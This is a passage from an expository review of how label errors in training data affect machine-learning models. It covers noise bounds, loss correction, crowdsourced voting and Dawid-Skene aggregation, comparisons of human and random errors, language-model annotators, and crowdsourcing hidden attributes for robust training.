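*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) extended the analysis to many other kinds of damaged data. It found that noise whose effect can be mathematically undone changes the constant in the error bound but not the rate at which the error falls. If quadrupling the data halves the remaining error with clean labels, it does the same with noisy ones.

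### Where more data stops helping

Zhu and colleagues give the most useful statement of when the rule applies. For each input, they compare how clearly the noisy labels favour their most common answer with how clearly the true labels do. The ratio, which they call relative signal strength, is zero wherever the most common noisy label is wrong. Suppose that the ratio is above $\kappa$ for all but a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. Then a model that ignores the noise makes more errors than the best possible classifier by at most roughly

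$$\epsilon + \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}},$$

where $V$ measures how flexible the model is. They also prove that no method trained only on the noisy labels can do much better in the worst case.

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. Under random flips with two classes, $\kappa$ is $1-2\eta$ for every input and $\epsilon$ is zero, which gives the $(1-2\eta)^2$ rule. With $K$ classes and evenly spread errors, $\kappa$ is $1-K\eta/(K-1)$. At a noise rate of 50%, training therefore needs about 4.1 times as much data as with clean labels for 100 classes and about 5.1 times as much for ten classes, while two-class labels carry no information.

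The case for tolerating errors therefore depends on $\epsilon$ being small. If workers mislabel some kind of example more often than not, those examples count toward $\epsilon$, and collecting more labels from the same workers will not remove them.

### Correcting the loss

Errors in two-class labels can do harm even at moderate rates if workers make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose workers screening comments for abuse miss 30% of the abusive ones and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. If a certain type of comment is abusive 60% of the time, workers will label it abusive with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%. A model that follows the labels will therefore classify that type as harmless, and more data will make this mistake more certain.

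In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) worked out two remedies for such errors. The first is to weight the examples. With the error rates above, an unweighted model learns to call a comment abusive only if the true probability that it is abusive is over 66.7%. Weighting mistakes on comments labelled "abusive" by 0.6 and mistakes on comments labelled "harmless" by 0.4 moves the cut-off back to 50%.

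The second remedy changes the loss itself. Write the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $\rho_{+1}$ and $\rho_{-1}$ be the probabilities that a worker flips each. If $\ell(t,y)$ is the ordinary loss for output $t$ and label $y$, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde{\ell}(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}}.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the workers' random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Suppose both flip rates are 20%, and the model's output has a loss of 0.1 against the true label and 2.3 against the false one. If the worker gave the true label, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 2.3)/0.6 = −0.63. If the worker gave the false one, it is (0.8 × 2.3 − 0.2 × 0.1)/0.6 = 3.03. The first case happens 80% of the time and the second 20%, so the average is 0.1, the same as with clean labels.

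The correction removes the bias but makes the losses more scattered. The two possible losses were 2.2 apart and are now 3.67 apart, an increase by a factor of 1/0.6. This scatter averages out over more examples, and the number needed grows with the square of that factor. Training therefore needs about 2.8 times as many examples, which matches the table's figure for a 20% label error rate.

Natarajan and colleagues tested both remedies on small datasets, including an artificial one with two banana-shaped clouds of points. There, a support vector machine, a standard classifier, scored 90.8% with clean labels, 90.6% with 20% of them flipped and 88.5% with 40% flipped. Both classes had the same flip rate, which made the weights equal too, so this was ordinary training. On points that a straight line could separate, the corrected loss reached 98.5% with 40% flipped.

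The corrected loss did less well on six real datasets. With 20% of labels flipped, its accuracy was between 70% and 88%. With 40% flipped, its accuracy on four of the six was within about three points of always picking the more common class. The datasets were small. One, on heart disease, has 270 patients, and by the $(1-2\eta)^2$ rule, 270 labels with 40% errors are worth about 11 clean ones. In theory, enough data makes up for the errors, but a medical study may never have enough.

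A trainer also needs the error rates to use the corrected loss. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the practical bottleneck of such methods, because estimating the rates takes clean labels, repeated labels or further assumptions. Natarajan and colleagues instead tried several rates and kept whichever worked best on held-out noisy data. They found that moderately wrong rates did little harm.

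### What neural networks do with wrong labels

These guarantees concern models that are not too flexible for the amount of data. A neural network can have more adjustable parameters than training examples, which makes $V$ so large that the bound gives no useful limit on the error. For *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels had all been replaced with random ones. The networks learned to reproduce the random labels but did no better than chance on test images.

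Chance accuracy is expected there, since fully random labels carry no information. The experiment matters to the argument because a network that can memorise a whole set of false labels can also memorise the false ones in a partly correct set, so it does not filter out errors automatically.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) is the best-known evidence for this view. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled handwritten digit, and the trained network still scored above 90% on the test set. If every digit is equally likely to come up, about ten of the 100 random labels are right by chance, so the right answer has about 11 labels out of 101 and each wrong answer has about ten. The researchers noted that training with this much noise took a considerably larger dataset. Recognising handwritten digits is also an easy task,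 so a network can lose some accuracy and still score well.

Recent results with randomly flipped labels are mixed. Moturu and colleagues trained only the last two layers of an image network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, after setting aside 15% of the training images for validation. Accuracy was 80.85% with clean labels and 75.20% with 50% random flips. By the rule above, having half the labels wrong is like having a quarter of the data. The loss may have been under six points because an image network that already extracts useful features needs few examples to fit its last layers.

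They also trained whole networks, pretrained on ordinary photographs, on ten sets of small medical images. This table shows the accuracy after ordinary training for six of the ten.

| Images | Clean labels | 20% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 98.5% | 97.4% | 94.7% |
| Colon tissue | 95.5% | 94.7% | 92.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 89.0% | 86.7% | 84.2% |
| Skin lesions | 79.9% | 74.4% | 68.0% |
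| Retina scans | 75.7% | 71.4% | 60.8% |
| Kidney cells | 68.7% | 61.3% | 31.8% |

At 20% noise, the network lost no more than 7.5 points on any of the ten sets. At 50%, it lost fewer than eight points on five of them but 37 on the kidney cells. The kidney set is the largest of the ten, so size alone did not prevent the loss. Ordinary training missed some of the information in the labels, since the same network reached 52.2% when Moturu and colleagues used their own method, which keeps adjusting the weight of each example according to how closely the model agrees with its label.

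The chest X-rays have only two classes, pneumonia or not. If half of their labels had been wrong, the network could have learned nothing from them, yet it scored 84.2%. The program probably drew its replacement labels from both classes, so only about 25% were wrong.

Tolerating label errors is therefore largely a matter of keeping the network from memorising them. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on features that a network had learned without labels. They made no adjustment for the noise, yet got the best score at the time on CIFAR-N, a benchmark of photographs with real human labelling mistakes. This is some evidence that the optimistic view holds for human mistakes as well as artificial flips. Khan and Misri's message-sorting model lost almost no accuracy when 10% of labels were randomly flipped, so pretrained text models may be similarly tolerant.

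### Several labels for each item

The other way to improve label accuracy is to have several people label the same item. If three workers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority is right 83.7% of the time with five workers and 97.4% with twenty-one.

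Snow, O'Connor and colleagues compared Mechanical Turk workers with experts on five language tasks in *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (2008). For rating the emotions in news headlines, they needed an average of four non-expert labels per item to match the quality of an expert's.

A majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method avoids this, although nobody knows the true answers at the start, by going in a circle:

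1. Guess the probability of each answer for each item from the share of workers who gave it.
2. Treat those probabilities as true and estimate how common each answer is. Then fill in each worker's confusion matrix.
3. Work out new probabilities for each item. For each possible answer, multiply how common it is by the probability, from the matrices, that these workers would give the labels they gave. Then scale the results so that they add up to one.
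4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the second step estimates that Ana is right 90% of the time and that Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, on a question where "yes" and "no" are equally common. Ana answers "yes" and the other two answer "no". The score for "yes" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the score for "no" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The method therefore gives "yes" a probability of 80%, against the majority.

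Estimating the workers' confusion matrices takes a lot of labels. As Ibrahim and colleagues explain, the number of unknowns grows with the number of workers times the square of the number of classes. With ten digits, each worker's matrix has 90 free numbers, but someone who labelled 20 images has seen only about two of each digit.

In *CROWDLAB*, Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022) address the common case where many items have only one or two labels. They found that majority votes are wrong most often on these items. Their method trains a classifier on the majority labels, then counts its predictions as votes alongside the workers' labels. The classifier's weight depends on how often it agrees with the majority on items with several labels, and each worker's weight depends on how often they agree with other workers. On real image data, this method identified correct labels better than Dawid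 and Skene's, because the classifier can use what it learned from similar images.

### Another label or another example?

A second label on an already labeled item costs the same in wages as a first label on a new item. The $(1-2\eta)^2$ rule gives a rough comparison of the two uses. This table applies it to 1,000 labels from workers who are right 70% of the time.

| Labels per item | Accuracy of majority vote | Items | Worth in clean examples |
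|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1,000 | 160 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 333 | 107 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 200 | 91 |
| 21 | 97.4% | 48 | 43 |

If unlabelled items are free, it is best to buy one label per item, even when 30% of the labels are wrong. Buying several labels per item can be worthwhile when items are expensive, as with medical scans. At the same error rate, three labels per item are as good value as one if a new item costs about as much as a label, and five are as good as three if it costs about twice as much. Extra labels are less useful when workers are more accurate. If workers are right 90% of the time, three labels are better value than one only if an item costs more than about four labels.

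Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied the same choice in *Get Another Label?* (2008) and found that repeated labelling often helps when labels are noisy, sometimes even if they are not especially cheap. They also found that it helps more if the extra labels go to the most doubtful items. The table is less favourable to repetition because it assumes that the training method makes full use of noisy labels, and many methods do not.

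In *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (2018), Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar studied the case where each item has only one label. Dawid and Skene's method can't estimate workers' reliability in this case, because no two workers label the same item. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar instead train a model on all the labels, estimate each worker's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions, and then retrain the model using those estimates. They proved that, for a fixed budget, it is better to label many examples once than fewer examples several times, provided the workers are good enough.

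The same reasoning applies to the choice between experts and crowds. Van Rooyen and Williamson advise buying the type of label that gives the most value for its price until it runs out, and then the next best. If experts make 5% errors and crowdworkers 20%, an expert label is worth 0.81 of a clean label and a crowd label is worth 0.36, so the crowd is the better buy if it charges less than 44% of the expert's price. Their own bounds put the break-even price at 63% or 67%, so the calculation gives only a range.

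### The assumption underneath

All these calculations assume that workers make mistakes independently of each other and of the example. The extra-data rule fails if errors concentrate on certain examples, and voting fails if workers make the same mistakes.

Angluin and Laird said their model suits cases where the examples come from a reliable source and a separate labeller makes random mistakes. Theories at the other extreme assume that an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that the noise rate is then essentially a lower limit on the error of any learning method. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a team needs 1.6 times as much data, but if an adversary chose them, no amount of data is sure to bring the error much below 10%.

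He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested voting in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They had 415 Mechanical Turk workers sort 3,177 pieces of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as background, method and finding. They screened the workers, removed those who did badly and collected 20 labels per piece with each of two page designs. If the workers had been right only half the time and erred independently, 20 votes would have picked the right category for more than 95% of the pieces. The best of eight ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's, reached 81.5%, evidently because the workers made many of the same mistakes.

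OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored 83.6% alone. Adding its labels to the crowd's raised two of the eight methods to 87.0% and 87.5%. The crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other four categories, so adding a labeller with different weaknesses raised accuracy to a level that more votes from the same crowd could not reach.

Dawid and Skene's method cannot detect a mistake that every worker makes, as with the upside-down 6s, because workers who always agree with each other look reliable.

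## The case that human errors do more harm than random ones

When every worker makes the same mistake on a kind of example, neither majority voting nor training a model corrects it. The most common label for those examples is wrong, and the model learns it as readily as a correct one because nothing in the labels shows that it is a mistake.

### Why it matters that errors agree

Suppose 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong, and a model learns the more common label for each kind of example. With clean labels, it would get everything right. The table shows the best accuracy it can reach under four ways of distributing the same errors, and how much data it needs according to the $(1-2\eta)^2$ rule.

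| Where the wrong labels fall | Best accuracy | Data needed to match clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| On all examples, each wrong 10% of the time | 100% | 1.6 times |
| On a quarter of the examples, wrong 40% of the time | 100% | 25 times, for that quarter |
| On a sixth of the examples, wrong 60% of the time | 83% | No amount is enough |
| On a tenth of the examples, always wrong | 90% | No amount is enough |

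When 10% of all labels are wrong, errors spread over a sixth of the examples reduce accuracy more than errors concentrated in a tenth, because a bare majority of wrong labels is enough to make the model learn the wrong answer. If slightly more than half the labels were wrong on a fifth of the examples, the model would lose nearly 20 points of accuracy, twice the noise rate. In the bound that Zhu and colleagues proved, such examples make up the share $\epsilon$ that more data cannot reduce. Someone who knows only the overall noise rate can't tell these cases apart.

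Several teams have studied how much of real human error belongs in the last two rows by training the same model twice, once on labels with mistakes that people made and once on labels with artificial mistakes at about the same rate.

### Mistakes by people and by programs

Chong and colleagues used the tweets that both experts and crowdworkers had labelled. They corrupted the labels with each kind of error at eight levels between 0% and 20%, then fine-tuned a pretrained language model (continued its training) on each version. Accuracy on clean test labels stayed high with random or class-based flips, but fell steadily as the noise rate rose when the errors came from the annotators' own disagreements. Their explanation is that human mistakes depend on the text, so the text contains clues to when a mistake will occur, which a model can learn.

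The same contrast appears with photographs in CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images relabelled by Mechanical Turk workers. In the study that introduced CIFAR-N, the workers' errors depended on the individual picture and not just on its class. Networks memorised these errors differently from random errors drawn from a class-by-class table of error rates, and existing training methods handled them less well. However, a simple classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained on pretrained features did well on this benchmark, so the difficulty can be overcome.

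Merdjanovska and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, using their six flawed label sets for names in news sentences. For each set, they fine-tuned a pretrained language model separately on the real labels and on the simulated version with random errors in the same class-by-class proportions. All results are F1 scores on clean test labels, averaged over three runs.

| Label set | Noise share, real | Model score, real errors | Noise share, simulated | Model score, simulated errors |
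|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 94.0 | – | – |
| Expert | 5.5% | 89.8 | 5.9% | 93.7 |
| Crowd++ | 15.3% | 86.7 | 17.9% | 88.9 |
| Distant | 31.3% | 70.8 | 39.2% | 74.5 |
| Crowd | 36.6% | 70.5 | 41.3% | 72.4 |
| Weak | 40.4% | 65.9 | 41.2% | 63.1 |
| LLM | 45.6% | 62.6 | 47.2% | 68.6 |

The difference is clearest for the expert labels, whose 5.5% noise lowered the model's score by 4.2 points, while slightly more simulated noise lowered it by 0.3. Real errors did more harm than simulated ones in five of the six sets, and by 2.5 points on average across all six, even though every simulated set had a higher share of noise. The exception is the set labelled by a vote among automatic sources, where the simulated errors did more harm by 2.8 points. For the crowd's majority vote, the gap of about two points is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the simulated labels had a noise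 share almost five percentage points higher, so the gap would probably have been wider at equal noise levels.

The simulated errors copied the proportions in which people confuse one type of name with another, so the difference must come from which particular names the annotators got wrong. In one example from Merdjanovska and colleagues, a crowdworker marked "Swiss" as a place, while the simulation marked "Grand Prix" as one. Another worker could easily make the same mistake with "Swiss" in the next article, but "Grand Prix" is likely to be labeled correctly in other sentences.

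The model's predictions fit this explanation. Merdjanovska and colleagues looked separately at test names that were mislabelled in the training data. At the two lowest noise levels, a model trained on simulated errors tagged these names about as well as names it had seen with the right label. A model trained on real errors tagged them badly at every noise level. The model also memorised real errors from the start of training but simulated ones only later, so stopping training early avoids fewer of the real errors.

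Crowd++ uses the correct label whenever at least one worker gave it, so most of its remaining errors occur where every worker was wrong. A model trained on it scored 86.7, compared with 70.5 for one trained on the same workers' majority vote. A better way of combining these workers' answers could therefore have gained at most 16.2 points, and any real method would gain less, because building Crowd++ requires knowing the correct labels. The errors remaining in Crowd++ lowered the score by 7.3 points compared with clean labels, and no rule for choosing among these workers' answers can remove them.

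### When the errors pile up on one answer

Human errors differ from random flips in several ways. Khan and Misri made a narrower comparison, between random flips and flips between easily confused labels, in the same 2,818 short messages. Their model scored 86.9% with clean labels. Random flips lowered the score by 0.2 points at a rate of 10%, 3.4 points at 20% and 8.7 points at 40%. Flips between easily confused labels lowered it by 7.4 points at 20%, nearly as large a drop as random flips caused at 40%.

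Human errors do more harm than random ones because they concentrate on a confusable label, which then competes with the right one. In one task with twelve possible labels, if 20% of the labels flip at random, a question about logging in still has the right label 80% of the time, and each of the eleven wrong labels appears about 1.8% of the time. If all the flips go to "password", that label appears 20% of the time. When 40% of the labels flip, the right label appears 60% of the time, compared with 3.6% for each wrong label if the flips are random and 40% for "password" if they all go there. Above 50%, "password" becomes more common than the right label.

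Khan and Misri also trained a simple classifier, which counts words and sequences of letters, on the same corrupted labels. It lost 19.5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped at random and 35.1 points when 40% were flipped to confusable ones.

The runs on smaller clean sets show how many clean messages each noisy set was equivalent to. With 20% random flips, training on all 2,818 messages gave 83.5% accuracy, between the results for 987 and 1,413 clean messages. With 20% confusable flips, accuracy was 79.4%, about the same as two runs on 564 clean messages, which scored 78.7% and 80.9%. The $(1-2\eta)^2$ rule predicts that the confusable set would be equivalent to about 1,010 clean messages. The actual figure was roughly half that, so a team that used the rule to plan its budget would have bought far too little data.

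The experiment has several limitations. It used no human labels. A language model wrote every message and its label, and Khan and Misri kept a message only if the same model gave the same label when prompted again without it. Each noisy result comes from a single run, although the gap between the two kinds of flip is far larger than the spread between runs on the full clean data. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable answers based on how models trained on clean data behaved on the test messages, which they say can only exaggerate the harm.

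Plausible mistakes do seem to often be the confusable answer, however. Khan and Misri had a second language model from a different family label the test messages, and it disagreed with 3.5% of the existing labels. In 33 of these cases it chose a different option from a list, and in 16 of those it chose the one their confusable flips would have used. They estimate that a 3.5% error rate would lower the score by 0.1 points if the errors were random and by 1.3 points if they were all confusable.

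### Cases where real errors did less harm

The best-known evidence on the other side concerns web labels, which a search engine assigns without anyone looking at the image. If it returns an image for the word "cannon", the image goes into the training set as a cannon. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected 212,588 images this way and asked three to five workers whether each image's label was correct. They then replaced a share of the correctly labelled images in two training sets with web images whose labels the workers had rejected. For comparison, they flipped the same share of labels at random. They trained networks at ten noise rates from 0% to 80%, both from scratch and starting from a pretrained network.

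| Dataset and starting point | Accuracy with random flips | Accuracy with web errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| 100 kinds of object, pretrained | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| 196 models of car, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| 196 models of car, pretrained | 70.0% | 82.4% |

These figures are averages over the ten noise rates, using the best accuracy reached at any point in training. Web errors did far less harm in three of the four cases and about the same in the fourth. In that case, the network had already been trained on a large collection that included the same 100 kinds of object with good labels, so wrong labels could do little harm.

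Jiang and colleagues suggest that wrong web images do less harm because they resemble the right ones. *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution* (2022) adds a more specific reason, that most of the wrong web images in the study show things that belong to none of the classes. Suppose a search for one model of car returns a photograph of a dashboard. The network wrongly learns to associate dashboards with that model, but no test image shows a dashboard. If a program instead gives that model's label to a photograph of another model on the list, the network learns something false about a car that appears in the test images.

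This limits how far the result applies to crowdsourcing. The workers in the experiment found the errors but did not make them. When crowdworkers choose from a fixed list, most of the items they mislabel do belong elsewhere on the list, and the model will have to classify similar items later.

The harm from web errors was also harder to reduce. Jiang and colleagues designed a training method that gives less weight to examples with a high loss and blends pairs of images together. For networks trained from scratch on the 100 kinds of object, it raised accuracy with random flips by 12.6 points, to 70.9%, but accuracy with web errors by only 2.1 points, to 67.0%. Random flips then did less harm than web errors, though on the cars web errors remained far less harmful. Stopping training early also helped little against web errors, because the networks' final accuracy was close to their best, and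 on the cars almost identical to it.

A medical study is more relevant to this question because people made its annotation errors. In people with epilepsy, the brain produces brief electrical "spikes" between seizures, and doctors look for them in recordings of the brain's magnetic field to find where the seizures begin. In *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations*, Mouches, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained two small networks to find these spikes. The original annotations came from routine hospital work, in which experts marked enough clear spikes to locate the source without trying to mark them all. Three experts then reviewed the annotations with the help of a model's suggestions. They rejected 1,229 of the 3,323 original marks (37%) and ended with 4,664 spikes.

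The networks' best F1 scores were 0.46 and 0.44, and scores stayed about level through three rounds of correcting the annotations and retraining, though the networks found slightly more of the true spikes. Mouches and colleagues then corrupted annotations at random, relabelling a share of the spikes as normal signal and marking an equal number of normal stretches as spikes. Performance dropped sharply once that share passed 10%, and at 37% it was lower than with the original annotations. They concluded that the experts' wrong marks often resembled true spikes.

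If anything, the comparison understates the contrast, because the original annotations also lacked about 2,570 of the spikes in the final set and so contained more errors than the random version. However, an F1 score of 0.46 leaves it unclear whether networks this small could have benefited from better labels at all. The experts saw the model's suggestions while correcting, which may have led them to accept false spikes, and one neurologist made the test annotations for ten patients. All the annotators were specialists, and crowdworkers' false marks might look less like spikes.

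### Which errors to expect trouble from

The experiments suggest that whether human or random errors do more harm depends largely on the amount of data. Random flips make the correct label harder to learn, especially when each class has few examples. They did the most damage on the car dataset, which has about 42 training images per car model, compared with at least 500 per class in the object dataset. Spikes are also rare in the recordings, so when Mouches and colleagues marked random stretches of signal as spikes, they filled a small class with examples that looked nothing like spikes.

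Pretraining, by contrast, makes human errors more harmful relative to random ones. A pretrained network already recognises most of what it needs, so scattered errors can have little effect on it, as with the random flips in the experiments on tweets and news. But it still learns plausible mistakes that recur. This would explain why the text experiments, which all used pretrained models, mostly found that human errors were worse. Because teams now rarely train a text model from scratch, these experiments are probably the better guide for text.

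The harm also depends on which examples are mismarked. A wrong mark on something that looks almost like a spike slightly moves the network's dividing line between "spike" and "no spike", and only the few test examples near the line change sides. A wrong mark on a clear case does more damage if it recurs, since clear cases are common. Errors on borderline cases therefore do fairly little harm as long as they go in both directions. If workers always resolve doubtful cases in the same direction, the line moves permanently, and every doubtful test example on the wrong side of it counts as an error.

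Before paying for a full relabelling, a team can check this on its own data by having an expert relabel a few hundred items and sorting the workers' mistakes by kind. If the mistakes are spread across many wrong answers, the team can buy more labels. If most labels on some kind of item are wrong, or one wrong answer is nearly as common as the right one, more labels from the same workers will reinforce the error.

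### Experts, students, crowdworkers and language models

If errors that agree are the main danger, a project should care about who makes them. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had four kinds of annotator label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, annotators decided which of five subjects, such as food or service, a sentence was about, and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the subject.

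Three people labelled each sentence in the crowd and student versions, and a majority vote decided the label. The crowdworkers came from Prolific. The language model Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, labelled every sentence five times after seeing 30 examples. The expert, a doctoral student who had helped make the original dataset, revised its labels. Two experts had separately labelled 924 test sentences.

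| Annotators | Agreement, easier task | Model score, easier task | Agreement, harder task | Model score, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 85.6 | 32.4 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 85.7 | 50.5 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 97.2 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 66.2 |
| Expert | – | 86.4 | – | 71.5 |

When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was fine-tuned on each set of labels, the source of the labels changed its F1 score by at most 1.5 points out of 100 on the easier task. On the harder task, it scored 6.0 points higher with the expert's labels than with the crowd's. The F1 scores of two smaller models were 8.9 and 12.7 points lower with the crowd's labels than with the expert's. Crowdworkers often marked too many words or split one phrase into several. Part of the expert's advantage may also come from labeling conventions, because the expert revised the labels under updated rules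 on which words to mark, and the test labels reflect the same revisions.

Two of the students misread the instructions and marked every subject that a sentence did not mention as "neutral". Agreement fell to about 51 and 52 in two of the five batches, yet models trained on the students' labels did as well as those trained on the crowd's, probably because two students who had understood the task outvoted each one who had not. If unclear instructions had misled all three, voting would not have corrected the mistake.

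The language model's five answers agreed with each other far more than any group of people did, but its labels were no better for training than the students'. High agreement can mean little here because one model asked five times repeats its mistakes. Merdjanovska and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5, an older model, whose labels had the largest gap between real and simulated errors, at 6.0 points. Machine errors may therefore be even more systematic than human ones, although stronger models make fewer of them.

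The models were cheaper than the crowdworkers. Donhauser and colleagues paid about £0.41 per sentence for three crowdworkers. They put the cost per sentence at no more than $0.0025 for running Gemma themselves and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time. Much stronger models than Gemma were already available, and one of them might have closed some of the gap to the expert.

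### Workers who ask a language model

These comparisons assume that the crowdworkers did the work themselves. Donhauser and colleagues forbade outside help, but acknowledge that some students or crowdworkers may have used language models anyway. They could not measure how often this happened.

Workers who paste questions into the same language model would make the same errors. If two of three workers do this and the model is right 80% of the time, their identical answers always form the majority, so the majority is also right only 80% of the time. Three independent workers who were each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time.

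Ordinary quality checks are unlikely to catch workers who all consult the same language model, because these workers would agree with each other very well and a requester who selects for agreement would keep them. Low agreement revealed the careless workers that Chong and colleagues had trouble with on Mechanical Turk, who spent implausibly little time on a text and often disagreed with experts and with each other. After the researchers added four conditions to the task, agreement rose from 0.131 to 0.464 for film reviews and from 0.014 to 0.556 for product reviews, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

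### Better tasks and practised workers

Task design can prevent some of the errors that workers share. Diao and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties*, asked workers on Prolific to sort 1,200 photographs of birds, vehicles and musical instruments into 12 categories, and compared three versions of the task. The first gave only the category names. The second arranged the names in a tree, so that a worker chose "bird" before choosing a kind of bird. The third kept the tree but replaced the names with visual features, such as a crimson face and yellow-and-black wings for a goldfinch, so that workers could answer without having heard of a goldfinch.

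In tasks of 50 images, agreement rose from 0.912 with names alone to 0.937 with the tree and 0.974 with the visual descriptions, where 1 is perfect. The time per task rose from 4.1 to 5.5 minutes and the pay from £1 to £1.50. Diao and Giunchiglia also report an earlier experiment on ImageNet images, in which eight networks all scored 4.5 to 13.9 points higher with labels from the descriptive design than with labels from names alone.

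Those gains are hard to interpret because Diao and Giunchiglia tested on 20% of the images, which seem to carry labels from the same design as the training images. If so, a network could score higher because consistent labels are easier to predict, whether or not they are more accurate. Testing every network against the same expert labels would have shown whether the networks had become more accurate.

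Annotators also improve with practice, though the effect on models is small. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people, including psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers, label written dialogues for 20 persuasion techniques. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again. On average, they kept only 65% of their original technique labels the second time.

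Markiewicz and colleagues gave 30 labelled dialogues as examples to the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 and measured how far its answers overlapped with the annotators' majority on the main set, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). It scored 0.521 with labels from the first round and 0.536 with labels from the second. A smaller model, fine-tuned on all the dialogues labelled in both rounds, went from 0.268 to 0.275. The same people had labelled the main set between the two rounds, so some of the gain may reflect habits they had formed by then rather than better judgement.

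## The case for crowdsourcing hidden attributes

The model that told waterbirds from landbirds by their backgrounds would not have improved with better target labels. Robust training can help such a model, but it requires a record of the hidden attribute for every training example. Srivastava and colleagues argue that crowdworkers can use common sense to provide these records, even when nobody has measured the attribute or told the workers what it is.

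### A link that depends on something unrecorded

The paper's opening example is a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. The training data come from the general population and have no column for smoking, perhaps for privacy reasons. In the invented figures below, a tenth of each weight group has smoked.

| Share with heart disease | Never smoked | Have smoked | General population | Clinic for former smokers |
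|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obese | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Not obese | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 30% |

A model trained on the general population learns that obese patients have a higher risk of heart disease. In the clinic, they have a lower risk. But the risk for each combination of weight and smoking is the same in both places. As with the rotated digits, $p(y \mid x)$ changes between training and test but $p(y \mid x, c)$ does not, where $x$ is weight, $y$ is heart disease and $c$ is smoking.

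Their Proposition 1 gives a test for whether a set of hidden attributes $c$ is complete. Once $x$ and $c$ are known, whether a patient came from the training data or the clinic must give no further information about $y$. If the clinic's patients were also much older, smoking alone would fail this test. A researcher can use the proposition to check a proposed $c$ against a causal diagram, but not to find $c$.

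Changes in $p(y \mid x)$ are common in tabular data about people. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 172 pairs of training and test distributions from eight such datasets and found that these changes were the most frequent type of shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables. Such changes are rarer in photographs because people label different images consistently.

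### Why the annotator must see the label

If the training data recorded smoking, the trainer could imitate the clinic by giving smokers more weight. Without a record, guesses can do the same job if they have the right frequencies. For each training pair $(x, y)$, an annotator draws a value of $c$ from $p(c \mid x, y)$, and since

$$p(x, y, c) = p(x, y)\, p(c \mid x, y),$$

the completed data have the same joint distribution as if someone had measured $c$.

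In the invented example, 40% of non-obese patients with heart disease have smoked, as have 7.6% of those without it. If annotators mark a random 40% of the first group and 7.6% of the second as smokers, they will be wrong about many individuals. But 30% of the patients they mark will have heart disease, the same share as among real smokers, so a trainer can prepare the model for the clinic by giving the marked patients more weight.

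Annotators who could not see the diagnosis would have to mark a tenth of the non-obese patients at random. Only 7.5% of the marked patients would then have heart disease, the same share as among all non-obese patients, so giving them extra weight would teach the model nothing.

An annotator who always gives the most likely answer would also make the method fail. Since 40% is less than half, that annotator would mark no non-obese patient as a smoker. A majority vote would have the same effect. Voting removes errors from target labels, but it can remove the variation in uncertain hidden attributes that the method depends on.

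None of this work is needed at test time, when the model uses only $x$.

### Training for the worst subpopulation

The trainer still has to choose the set $\mathcal{P}$ of test distributions to prepare for. In symbols, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) then solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

The methods differ in what they put into $\mathcal{P}$, called the ambiguity set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the group-based robust training of Sagawa and colleagues is one special case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a review, also covers sets that contain every distribution within a given transport distance of the training data. Transport distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution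 into the other.

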